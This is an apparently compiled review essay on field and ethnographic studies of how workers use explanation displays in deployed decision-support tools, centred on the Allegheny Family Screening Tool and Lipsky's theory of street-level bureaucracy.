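# Field and Ethnographic Studies of Explanation in Deployed AI Decision Support

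## What field studies of explanation examine, and what laboratory experiments leave out

A decision support tool is software that gives a score, an alert or a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Hospitals use such tools to flag patients who may be getting worse, child-welfare agencies to rank reports of maltreatment, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Many of these tools use statistical models too complicated for a user to follow, so designers often add an explanation display, which is anything on the screen meant to show why the tool gave its output or what the output means. Designers hope that workers who see the reasons will follow the tool when it is right and override its recommendation when it is wrong.

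Researchers have mostly tested explanations in experiments, with volunteers who work through prepared cases. A smaller body of field research examines deployed tools, those in routine use on real cases. An experiment can establish whether an explanation changes people's answers. Field researchers have to find out whether workers look at the explanation at all, what they do with it, and what happens to those who disagree with the tool.

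### A score of 19

Hurley (2018), in *Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?*, follows a call that a preschool teacher made to the child-abuse hotline in Pittsburgh in late November 2016. A three-year-old had described a man bleeding and shaking on the floor at home, and the teacher knew from the news that the mother's boyfriend had died there of an overdose. The call screener, who takes such reports and recommends whether to investigate, found allegations against the family going back to 2008, none of them substantiated. The new report did not meet the legal minimum for sending a caseworker.

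The Irish Examiner's reprint of Hurley's article, *Can an algorithm tell when kids are in danger?*, describes a screener using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each report from county records. The screener entered "low risk" and "no safety threat", then clicked on the tool's icon. A coloured bar appeared, running from a green 1 to a red 20, and the family's score was 19. Screeners had at most an hour to decide and usually took half that. This one was sceptical, but he and his supervisor screened the report in, which means they sent it for investigation.

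The bar showed no reasons for the score. Hurley, who had access to the county's files during an 18-month investigation, could list plausible ones: the mother's drug treatment and arrests, the criminal or drug histories of three fathers, and the children's diagnoses. He could not determine which had produced the 19. The screener would have needed hours just to find the records. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar problem at the same hotline some years later. A supervisor said that staff would see a 19 and find nothing in the allegations to explain it.

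### Kinds of explanation display

Designers could have put several kinds of display beside that number. The right-hand column below gives an invented example of each, as it might appear on a hotline screen.

| Kind of display | What it contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much each input raised or lowered the output | Earlier reports: +4. Mother's arrests: +2. |
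| Counterfactual | A small change to the inputs that would change the output | Without the father's records, the score would be 12. |
| Example-based | Past cases that resemble this one | Five families with similar records, and what happened to them |
| Predicted rate | What the output means as a frequency | Of 100 children with this score, so many entered foster care within two years. |
| Uncertainty range | How far off the prediction may be | Likely range: 15 to 20 |
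| Written rationale | Reasons in sentences, often from a language model | A paragraph that goes through the family's history |

For images, the usual display is a heatmap that colours the regions that weighed most in the model's output. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, groups the first three kinds of explanation by the question a user might ask: why this output, how to get a different one, and what else looks like this. (XAI is short for "explainable AI".) All three questions are about the model, so a feature attribution that ranks "mother's arrests" near the top doesn't establish whether the arrests put this child in any danger.

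### From rules to feature attribution

Computer programs displayed explanations before machine learning spread into offices and hospital wards. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s applied hundreds of if-then rules that engineers had drawn from specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program that gave advice on bacterial infections, let a doctor ask why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. It replied by printing the relevant rules, which showed the steps it had taken. Haag cites Gregor and Benbasat's influential 1999 review of research on such explanations for the view that explanations can improve decisions.

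Many modern models have no readable rules, so researchers developed methods that summarise a finished model's behaviour. Two of these, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), list the factors that contribute to an output. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for a case and its average output, and divides it among the inputs using a rule from game theory. If the average is 10 and the output for this case is 19, the contributions add up to 9.

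Very few researchers who publish on explainable AI check whether the explanations help anyone. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 128 (0.7%) reported a study with people.

### What the experiments found

In most experiments on explanation, researchers show participants cases with known correct answers, along with the model's output for each, and randomly choose which participants or cases also get an explanation. They then compare accuracy or adherence (the share of decisions that follow the tool) with and without explanations.

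Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time without help. A reasonably accurate model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, and the same model with heatmaps raised it by 4.4. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the researchers showed the clinicians deliberately biased models, one of which predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or more. The heatmaps for these models highlighted irrelevant features such as bone density, which ought to have warned the clinicians, but did not help them recover the lost accuracy.

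*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that also measured attention. In a quiet room, 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers, used a prototype that suggested changes to a nursing roster. Each person judged six suggestions with a short reason attached (for example, that a change would reduce overstaffing) and six without, while eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked. With reasons on the screen, the median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the roster itself fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Acceptance hardly changed, averaging 4.50 suggestions out of six with reasons and 4.44 without, though 16 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. The shift in gaze matters because the roster is where a planner would check whether the advice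 made sense. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons made checking less necessary, but it is also possible that people checked less even though they still needed to.

Haag combined 33 studies and found that explanations improved accuracy very little, by 0.09 standard deviations over the model's output alone. The gain was 0.05 in studies at low risk of bias, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.28 in those at high risk. The kind of explanation made no reliable difference. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes an experiment in which explanations also added little for experienced specialists. The 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were correct 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmap-style explanations.

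Two results from 2026 are more favourable. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who read step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4, by then an old model, scored 7.2 points higher than those who got its diagnosis in the standard format, with little or no explanation. Part of this advantage may have come from the model's own accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned step by step and 75% otherwise. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the model's output was correct. But the effect was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model was equally right or equally wrong in every format, a restriction that also removes cases where the format could have mattered most. Written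 reasoning that a doctor can check line by line may well be more useful than a heatmap, but this experiment can't settle the question.

The other favourable result comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of 420 papers on generative AI. Experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. In their earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), which covered mostly older kinds of AI, explanations made no significant difference.

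There is a theoretical reason to expect small effects. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, imagine an ideal decision-maker who always picks the best action given the available information. Write R for that person's expected payoff, X for the facts of the case, Ŷ for the model's prediction and Z for the explanation. A program computes Z from X and Ŷ, so Z contains nothing that was not already in them, and

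R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

An explanation can therefore help only people who don't extract everything from the facts in front of them. Everyone falls short of that to some degree, and a screener with half an hour and eight databases is especially likely to. The equation also assumes that the decision-maker has X. Participants in experiments usually have it on a single page, but the Pittsburgh screener did not, and he could have learned something from a list of contributing factors. So an explanation that adds almost nothing in an experiment might add more at work, and the experiment can't show whether it does.

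### What an experiment fixes in advance

Experimenters control several conditions that are uncertain in a workplace. Participants see the explanation because it is on the screen and their task is to look at it, whereas at work it may appear only after a click, on a screen full of other alerts. Participants also have time to read it, or at least are not interrupted by phone calls.

Participants in laboratory experiments normally decide alone, and nobody holds them accountable afterwards. At the Pittsburgh hotline, a screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides. Kawakami and colleagues found staff in the open office discussing puzzling scores with whoever sat nearby. Some staff also believed managers were monitoring how often they overrode the tool, and said they sometimes went along with scores they disagreed with, which in a dataset would look like trust.

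Haag could only include experiments that marked each decision right or wrong, but many decisions at work can't be marked this way. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, studied one such decision, how to treat sepsis, where experts disagree and the best action for a given patient is often unknowable. They asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud as they used a tool that recommended doses of fluids and of drugs to raise blood pressure. Explanations made the clinicians more confident but barely changed how often they agreed with the tool. The transcripts showed that some clinicians ignored the tool throughout, some relied on it in every case, and others accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. A further group "negotiated" by following one part of a recommendation and changing or postponing another, which a yes-or-no measure of adherence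 would miss.

Experiments are still needed, because random assignment isolates the effect of the explanation from other differences between wards or offices. They also allow tests that no hospital would permit in routine care. Jabbour and colleagues could test a deliberately biased model because no patient's treatment depended on it. The problem is that the field relies too heavily on experiments. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) points out that most research on how people work with AI consists of isolated trials in laboratories or on crowdsourcing platforms, where members of the public do small tasks for pay. Vaccaro and colleagues found that these crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, which is another reason to be cautious about applying results from one group to another.

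### Methods for studying a tool in use

Ethnographers observe people in their own setting over a long period, and usually also draw on interviews and documents. Ethnography suits questions that the researcher did not know to ask at the outset, such as how budgets, staff turnover or court deadlines affect how a score is used. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* is an ethnography conducted inside an agency. The method is slow and rarely covers more than a few sites.

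Contextual inquiry is shorter. The researcher sits beside a worker, watches them do their job and asks questions as they work. Kawakami and colleagues did this with nine call screeners and two supervisors, asking them to think aloud and keeping quiet during phone calls. Workers can explain their reasons while they are fresh, but the researcher may see few relevant moments. Of the 32 screening calls observed in this study, seven led to a recommendation made with the tool.

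Only interviews give access to beliefs, motives and past events, but they are limited to what people remember and are willing to describe. A worker may sincerely but wrongly report reading every explanation. Recordings of meetings don't rely on memory. They show what colleagues said about a score, the order in which they said it and whose view prevailed, but they don't capture thoughts people kept to themselves.

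Usage logs record clicks, page views and times. They cover every user for months, and can show that someone opened an explanation but not that the person understood it. Decision records, which pair each score with what the worker then did, have similar strengths and gaps. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) used records from the Pittsburgh hotline and indicated that staff often overrode scores that were wrong. Researchers could only guess from these records how staff recognized the errors. Kawakami and colleagues later observed staff doing so by using details from telephone calls that the model never received.

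A field experiment randomly assigns some workers, teams or cases in a workplace to get the tool or a new display, while others do not. The basic result is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of making the tool or display available, whether or not anyone used it. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, measured harm to children partly from hospital records that the tool's developers had never had. A field experiment can show that a tool changed outcomes, but explaining how usually also takes some of the other methods.

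### Questions for an investigator

Studying an explanation in use, or judging someone else's study of one, requires answering ten questions in order, because a mistake about what is on the screen makes all the later answers unreliable.

1. What exactly did the organisation install, who sees it, and at what point in the work?
2. What does existing theory about front-line public workers predict that they will do with it?
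3. Do people open and read the explanation?
4. What do colleagues say to each other about a score?
5. How do workers account for a result when the tool gives no reasons?
6. When they override it, what did they know that the model did not, and what did the organisation allow?
7. Who else receives the score or the explanation, and does anyone use it to justify a decision already made?
8. If the display changes, does the work change?
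9. Do the tool, and the overrides, leave patients, families or defendants better off?
10. How far do the answers hold beyond the people and places in the study?

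## Describing the tool as it is installed

An investigator first has to establish what the tool predicts and from which records, what appears on the screen, who sees it, what staff learned about the tool, and which rules apply once a score appears. Allegheny County has been unusually open about the Family Screening Tool at its Pittsburgh hotline, publishing the tool's methods, rules and evaluations. But these documents contradict one another in places, and hotline staff have at times carried out steps in an order the official procedure did not allow.

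### Terms of access

Kawakami and colleagues point out that public agencies rarely let researchers watch their staff at work. They came to the hotline as outside collaborators and did their analysis and writing independently of the department. Participation was voluntary, and one of the 13 workers agreed to notes but not to an audio recording. Managers might easily recognise a speaker in such a small office, so the researchers published details of workers' experience only as totals and removed the code numbers from the most sensitive quotations.

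The county also paid for two evaluations. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the consulting firm Hornby Zeller Associates received $95,424 to study how staff adopted the tool, and Stanford University received $310,000 to study its effects. Paid evaluators get access to the agency easily, but the client chooses the questions they study.

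For its 2023 audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union requested data instead, and the county supplied anonymised referral records from 2010 to 2014, the weights of several versions of the model, and three months of live data from early 2021. The auditors could use these to calculate how families would have scored under other rules, but not to learn how screeners interpreted the scores. They asked the county for comments twice and had received none by publication. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' recorded discussions.

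An agency may dispute an observer's findings even if it invited the observer in. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says it invited the writer Virginia Eubanks into the agency, but objects to "numerous inaccuracies" in her account.

A researcher should therefore agree the main terms in writing before the first visit, including whom the researcher may watch, whether managers can learn who took part, which documents and logs the agency will hand over, and what the agency may do with a draft. Letting the agency comment on the draft helps to catch mistakes, but giving it a veto is much worse because readers can't know what it removed. Keeping participation confidential from managers matters especially where, as in Pittsburgh, some staff already believe that someone is counting their overrides, because they could easily think the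 researcher is monitoring them too.

### What counts as "the algorithm"

Deciding what to describe was a bigger obstacle in Allegheny County than secret code. In *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), the county's Department of Human Services offered the first model's weights to anyone who asked. But "the algorithm" could mean just the formula, which in the second version was a weighted sum of 126 variables. It could also include the scripts that fetch those variables, the conversion of a probability into a score, the rule for showing one score per family, or the whole routine from phone call to decision.

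Ethnographers have argued for the wider view. Carrigan (2019), in *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique*, cites the anthropologist Nick Seaver's observation that social scientists who write about algorithms are mostly studying processes that include an algorithm. Seaver's *Algorithms as culture* proposes tactics that don't require a researcher to identify a single algorithm or gain full access. They suit an outsider who sees only part of the system at a time and has to keep moving between vantage points. At a hotline, a researcher could compare how the developers, a trainer, a screener and a supervisor each describe the tool.

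A researcher can also use the algorithm to get people talking, a tactic that sociologists call algorithmic triangulation. At the hotline, the researcher could ask a screener to predict a score before running the tool and then explain any difference between the two. The researcher might learn what the screener believes about the model, even without seeing the code.

The county's technical problems support the wider view. Its 2019 FAQ describes how the classification of mental-health diagnoses changed after the developers built the first model, so some inputs became much more or less common than in the data used to set the weights. Some scripts looked for information in the tables for finished records, but during a call that information was still in temporary tables. Either problem could change a family's score, and someone who read only the formula would have missed both.

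### What the score predicts

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of how likely a child is to experience harm within two years. The developers' report on the second version, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), defines it more narrowly, as a prediction of whether a court will have the child removed from home within two years.

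The two can differ because a removal also depends on what the agency notices and what it asks the court to do. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the agency's involvement was bound to raise the risk, since only the agency can remove a child. The county replies that removal is "reasonably independent" of the agency because a judge decides and lawyers represent all the parties.

The tool's developers, Vaithianathan and colleagues, compared its scores with hospital records. Children in high-risk reports had 1.73 times the odds of a hospital visit for injury compared with other reported children. The odds ratio was 1.41 for Black children and 1.89 for non-Black children. The developers also looked at cancer, which a maltreatment score should not predict, and found no strong relationship overall. But among non-Black children, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68 and statistically significant.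 The score is therefore associated with injury, though for non-Black children it may partly reflect illness or hospital use in general.

The first version of the tool used two models. One predicted whether a child would be removed from home if the county investigated, and the other predicted whether the hotline would receive a new report about the child if it didn't. Screeners saw the highest score from either model for any child in the report. The score of 19 shown in Pittsburgh in November 2016 may therefore have predicted another call to the hotline rather than a removal. The developers dropped the second model in late 2018, partly because parents in a custody dispute can make repeated reports when there is no serious abuse.

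An accuracy figure also needs a version and a date. The usual measure here is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed had a higher score than a randomly chosen child who stayed at home. Random scores would give 50%. The developers first reported about 77% for the removal model, but they had put some siblings in the training data and others in the test data. The county later corrected the figure to 70%. The second version's AUC was 76% overall, 74.4% for Black children and 77.4% for others.

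### From a probability to a label

The 1 to 20 scale is a ranking. The developers sorted their historical records of children by predicted probability and divided them into 20 equal groups, so a score of 20 means that the child's predicted probability would have been in the top 5% of those records. The ACLU notes that courts remove fewer than half of the children with the top score, so a 20 does not mean that removal is nearly certain.

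The tool then rates a family by its highest-scoring child. The ACLU gives the example of three children aged 5, 10 and 15 with scores of 5, 10 and 18. Even if the report concerns only the youngest, the screener sees a high-risk label for the whole household.

This rule makes high scores more common. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of the children's records. If two children's scores were independent, the chance that at least one was that high would be 1 − 0.85², or 28%. Siblings share parents and records, so the real increase is smaller, but Vaithianathan and colleagues put 24% of all reports in the high-risk group. The ACLU reported 33% for Black households and 20% for others.

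The county calls the rules attached to the score "protocols" and has changed them several times. The most recent set below comes from Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

| Date | What the score predicts | High-risk rule | Low-risk rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | Removal within two years, or a new report within two years | Removal score of 18 or more | None |
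| April 2019 | Removal within two years | Family score above 17 and a child under 16 | Family score below 11 and all children 12 or older |
| April 2024 | Removal within two years | Family score of 18 to 20 and a child under 16 | Family score of 12 or less and all children 7 or older |

The software sets the decision to "screen in" for a high-risk result and "screen out" for a low-risk one. A supervisor can override either, but must justify in writing a decision to close a high-risk report. The low-risk rule has changed over time. For a family with children aged 8 and 10 and a score of 12, staff would have had a free choice in 2019, but by 2024 the software would have started them at "screen out".

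Since the second version, the screen has shown the number only when neither rule applies. Otherwise the screener sees a label such as "High-Risk Protocol". So a 19 should appear as a number only if every child in the report is at least 16. But a supervisor described to Kawakami and colleagues how staff puzzled over a 19 together. The supervisor may have been remembering the old screen, or staff may have had another way to see the number. Screenshots from each person's login would have shown which was true.

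The county's current page still describes the tool in the present tense but does not name a version. The ACLU reported a third version in use in 2023, and a label on one of the county's charts dates that version's scores to 2019, when the second version had just come into use. A description of the tool also includes its legal status. *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny*, an Associated Press story in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, reported in January 2023 that federal officials were looking into possible discrimination against families with disabilities.

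### Who sees the score, and when

The tool is not used to decide whether to investigate the most serious reports, because state law requires an investigation of any report of abuse or severe neglect. These made up 17% of reports in 2015. The tool supports decisions about the rest, but in April 2017 about 10% of incoming reports had no score because the county had little more than names and addresses. A study of "hotline decisions" that ignores these exclusions will use the wrong denominators.

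On paper, the screener takes the call, looks up the family's records, and rates the risk and the immediate threat to safety before running the tool. The screener then consults a supervisor, who makes the screening decision. Investigators and courts never see the score. In 2019 the county considered giving it to investigation managers, but according to the county's 2024 summary, access is still limited to screening staff.

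In late 2017 the hotline stopped working this way. It was short-staffed and calls had increased, so screeners began sorting reports into three piles (serious, possibly serious and probably not serious) before looking up the records or running the tool. Some families in the last pile turned out to have high scores, which in some cases were not found until a week or two later. Managers at the hotline did not report the problem. The county had no system for detecting it and admits in its FAQ that it was lucky to notice. It now tracks how long each report waits for a score. During those weeks, anyone who relied on the flow chart would have wrongly assumed that screeners had the score when they first judged a report.

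The word "mandatory" was also misleading. The county states on one of its web pages that allegations with the highest scores "must be investigated", but under the first version of the tool, staff screened in only 61% of the reports it marked as mandatory.

### What the county told its staff

Before the launch, screeners and administrators attended a three-hour course. According to the 2017 methodology, trainers worked through old cases and warned against trusting the scores too much. They taught that a low-scoring report could still be investigated and a high-scoring one closed, and that the score reflected only the family's history, not the current allegation.

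That last point stopped being true in late 2018, when the developers added the type of allegation to the model at screeners' request. Years later, a screener told Kawakami and colleagues that allegations made no difference, then added new ones to a case and saw the score rise. The screener's belief would have been correct under the first version. A list of the training staff received therefore needs dates, so the researcher can tell whether staff misunderstood the tool or had learned about an earlier version.

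The county and the tool's designers kept details of the model from staff because they feared that workers who knew too much would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. The worry was reasonable, since a screener chooses the category of allegation and enters the people involved. But the county had published a list of the model's variables on the web, and one screener still had to ask a visiting researcher how the tool worked. Secrecy also didn't clearly stop workers from adjusting the inputs. One worker described holding back when entering allegations to avoid raising the score unfairly.

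In a February 2017 survey, 89% of responding screeners said they understood the data behind the score, and 94% said they knew what it predicted. The survey's reported percentages are all consistent with 18 respondents, in which case 89% would be 16 people. But Kawakami and colleagues later found that most workers knew very little about how the tool worked or what data it used. Some staff had joined since the survey, and the model had changed. The methods also differed, and it is much easier to tick a box for "I understand the data sources" than to name them while working on a case. The county seems to have accepted the later finding, since in 2024 it planned a new training module on the science behind the tool.

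### What 37.5 hours on site can support

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours at the hotline, in two visits within two weeks, when the tool had been in use for about five years. They interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors, typically for about 45 minutes each. They also watched the screeners take 32 calls and make seven recommendations. In an hour and a half of observation, two supervisors made 14 decisions with the tool, or about one every six and a half minutes. The team sorted its notes and transcripts into 1,529 codes (short labels for what someone had said or done), then grouped these in stages into four broad themes.

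This is good coverage of the staff but thin coverage of their decisions. The county had 23 screener positions in 2019, so nine people were perhaps 40% of the screeners. A habit that affects 35% of screeners' recommendations could still go unseen, since the chance of missing it in seven independent cases is about 5%. For the supervisors' 14 decisions, the chance is the same for a habit that affects 19% of decisions. The true shares are higher, because several decisions came from the same person and so were not independent.

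The study can show that a practice exists and how it works, but not how common it is. Sometimes a single case is enough to contradict what people say about their own work. One screener had said that the score had never changed a recommendation, but then, while a researcher watched, switched from screening a report out to screening it in because the score was high. An interview alone would not have revealed this contradiction.

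Counts from the interviews also need care because the researchers added questions after the first visit, on how workers learned about the tool and discussed it with each other, and three screeners answered only the original set. If five people mention a topic, that may be five out of 13 or five out of 10. Having to think aloud may also make people pay more attention to the score than they normally would.

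A team that wanted frequencies would need far more time, since at the same rate it would take about 230 calls to observe 50 recommendations with the tool. The team could usually get the frequencies faster from the agency's decision records and spend its hours at the desk on what the records leave out.

### Checklist for the inventory

| What to record | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Terms of access: consent, confidentiality towards managers, the agency's rights over drafts | Read the signed agreement, and ask workers what they were told about the study |
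| Version of the model and of the rules, with dates | Ask for the change log, and repeat the question at each visit |
| Predicted outcome, time span and whose risk it is | Use the technical report, and compare it with the public description |
| Data sources, and cases that get no score | Follow a few live cases from the records to the output |
| Every screen the tool can produce, with any explanation | Take screenshots from each role's login |
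| Who sees the output | Ask people on both sides of each handover |
| The point at which it appears | Compare the times of the score and of the decision |
| Default decisions and the steps for an override | Find out how often staff follow the default |
| Training, and changes to the model since | Get the slides, then ask staff to explain the tool in their own words |
| What the agency keeps from staff, and why | Compare the staff materials with what the public can read |

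## What the theory of street-level bureaucracy predicts

Under the first version of the Allegheny tool, hotline staff closed 39% of the reports it marked for mandatory investigation. When they were short-staffed in late 2017, they began sorting reports before running the tool. The political scientist Michael Lipsky had described similar behaviour in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He wanted to explain why teachers, police officers, judges and welfare workers so often depart from their agencies' stated policies, although most of them want to do the job well. He called them street-level bureaucrats, meaning public workers who deal directly with people and have substantial discretion, or room to choose among actions within the rules.

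### How routines become policy

Lipsky starts with the workload. An observer in one court found that judges dealt with 72% of cases in a minute or less. Legal-aid lawyers with 80 to 100 clients might be actively working for only a dozen. Hiring more staff brings little lasting relief, because a service that is easier to reach attracts people who had gone without it. Lipsky compares this to the Long Island Expressway, where extra lanes drew new drivers until the traffic was as slow as before.

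The goals are also vague or in conflict. A child-protection agency, for instance, has to keep children safe and keep families together. Managers can rarely tell whether a decision was right because they don't know what would have happened otherwise, so they count things like arrests or closed cases. Workers then adapt to what managers count. When an employment agency began judging its counsellors by how many people they placed in jobs, the counsellors focused on people who were easy to place. Clients have little influence over any of this because most can't go elsewhere.

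Workers in this position can't give each person the attention the job calls for. They ration their time, settle for a narrower idea of the job, and sort clients by who seems worth the effort. Lipsky cites a study of two legal-aid offices where lawyers ran interviews from standard forms. In an average interview of 35 minutes, the lawyer interrupted the client 10.4 times and the client interrupted the lawyer 3.8 times. Lawyers who ask only about the usual problems will mostly find those, which makes the routine look sound.

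Together, these habits make up the policy that people experience. If hotline screeners always closed reports from ex-partners in custody disputes, closing them would be the county's policy for those families, whatever the manual said.

### Four predictions for a scoring tool

Lipsky wasn't writing about predictive scores, so these predictions extend his argument.

The first prediction is that workers will use the tool selectively. A screener with calls waiting gains little from a score that confirms an easy decision. An explanation that takes a minute to read should get even less attention, except in cases the screener expects to have to defend. Usage logs would count against this prediction if staff opened the explanation as often for easy cases as for hard ones, and as often on busy days as on quiet ones.

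The second prediction is that workers will use the score as a shortcut. Lipsky describes "rubber-stamping", in which workers accept someone else's judgement to avoid making their own, and a score could serve the same purpose. If so, workers will look up fewer records and follow the score more often as their workload grows. Evidence that they check just as thoroughly on the busiest days, and follow the score no more than usual, would count against this prediction. However, busy days may also bring different kinds of reports, which could distort the comparison.

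Both predictions follow from a lack of time, but one is that workers will neglect the tool and the other is that they will rely on it. A theory that fits either result is not much use, so investigators should work out in advance whether following the tool or ignoring it takes less effort. In Allegheny County, decisions are preselected and staff must justify closing a high-risk report in writing, so lack of time should push them towards following the tool. Where a tool only displays a number, ignoring it is quicker. By this reasoning, the 39% of mandatory reports that Allegheny staff closed fit poorly with the shortcut prediction, since staff often made the extra effort to disagree.

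Third, the theory predicts that staff will formally comply with the requirement to use the tool without changing their decisions. Managers can check whether staff ran the tool, but not whether they thought about the result. Wildeman's team calls this symbolic compliance, and distinguishes it from deferring to the score, correcting for its perceived flaws, and resisting it, for example by delaying its introduction. A lasting change in decisions once the score became available would count against the prediction.

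*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) came close to testing it. (Vaithianathan is one of the Allegheny tool's developers.) Because of a technical limitation, child-protection teams in a large county in the western United States could see a risk score in their morning screening sessions but not in the afternoon. The study compared how decisions changed in the two sessions, using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each representing one person in one report. With the score available, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the cases they accepted to a less intrusive track. The effects were small, did not extend to higher-risk reports, and faded after the early months.

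So the score did change decisions at first, which rules out purely symbolic compliance. The effect then faded, as Lipsky's theory would predict if staff returned to their old routines. But staff may also have learned in the morning which reports tend to score low and used that knowledge in the afternoon, which would shrink the gap between the sessions even if the tool still influenced decisions. A researcher would have had to observe the meetings to distinguish between these explanations.

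Fourth, the theory predicts that workers will adjust the inputs to get the result they think is right. Lipsky's best example comes from American veterans' hospitals, which could once treat outpatients only if they expected to admit them later. Doctors seem to have put many patients in this category without expecting to admit them. When the hospitals introduced ordinary outpatient care, the number of patients in the old category at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 within five months, and 51 patients transferred directly to the new programme.

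The evidence is indirect, but it suggests a prediction that can be tested on scoring tools. When an agency moves a cut-off, the information workers enter should also shift, putting more cases just on the side workers prefer. This applies only where workers' entries affect the score. The model in Haim and Vaithianathan's study relied on stored records and needed only basic intake details from the screener, who could therefore adjust much less than a caseworker rating parents on a checklist.

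### Do computers remove discretion or move it?

Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that the street-level bureaucrats Lipsky described were disappearing from some agencies. One of their two cases was the Dutch student grant system, which passed through three stages.

| Stage | What the computer did | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Street-level bureaucracy, before the mid-1960s | Nothing | Judged each student's ability and need, and set the amount |
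| Screen-level bureaucracy, largely in place by the early 1980s | Proposed a decision, and later made it | Pressed a button to accept; after 1986, mostly typed in forms |
| System-level bureaucracy, emerging from about 1996 | Decided, increasingly with data from students and other agencies | Maintained the system, answered questions and handled objections |

Officials under the old system sometimes used their discretion pettily. They decided that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department turned down students he saw arriving by car. Computerization ended such decisions, but designers had to translate the law into software, and their version of the rules on travel expenses applied to every student until a court rejected it. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that discretion had moved to the designers, whose choices affect thousands of people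 they never meet.

Some of the same shift has happened in Allegheny County. Staff there accept or reject a decision that the software preselects, much as Dutch grants officers did around 1980. By 2024 the county had raised the top of its low-risk range from 10 to 12, which changed the starting point for many families at once. A researcher who observed only the screeners would miss that change.

The comparison has limits, because Bovens and Zouridis restricted their argument to large agencies that apply detailed legal rules to thousands of routine cases, and left open whether it held for teaching, nursing or policing. A fixed fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit is easy to program, but a standard such as "substantial risk of imminent harm" is much harder, since someone has to judge what counts as substantial. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later applied the term "system-level"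 to organisations that use data science to direct their resources and interventions, though a hotline where a supervisor still decides each case is not yet one of these.

Buffat (2015) named the two sides of this dispute in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*. The curtailment thesis holds that technology reduces or abolishes the discretion of front-line workers, while the enablement thesis holds that it gives workers and citizens new resources for action. An explanation display could have either effect. A manager could use a list of contributing factors to challenge a worker who overrode the score. The worker, or a parent who obtained the list, could use it to object that the model had counted an old and irrelevant arrest. An investigator therefore needs to know who can see the explanation and who has to answer to whom.

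Evans and Harris (2004), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion*, dispute the assumption that more rules mean less discretion. They were responding to claims that managers had taken control of British social work and left workers free only in matters of style. They start from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's comparison of discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because of the ring of rules around it. Each new rule has to be interpreted, and a worker with several rules must also decide which one applies. For example, if a mentally ill person refuses to go into hospital, a social worker could treat this as a refusal of necessary treatment under mental-health law or as a request for help at home under community-care law.

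Vague rules can also suit politicians and senior managers, who can leave hard choices about resources to front-line staff and blame them when something goes wrong. Some workers respond by denying that they have any discretion and following procedure exactly, even when it harms the client. In a dataset, this would look like perfect adherence to a tool.

Consistency is hard to interpret for the same reason. One English authority introduced a matrix for rating clients' risks and needs, and some people feared that staff would manipulate the ratings to get them services. An audit of 307 cases found that staff used the matrix very consistently. Evans and Harris ask whether staff were consistently following the policy or consistently bending it in their clients' favour. They lean towards the second explanation, but only on anecdotal evidence. A second assessor who rated the same clients without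 knowing which services depended on the result could have helped settle the question.

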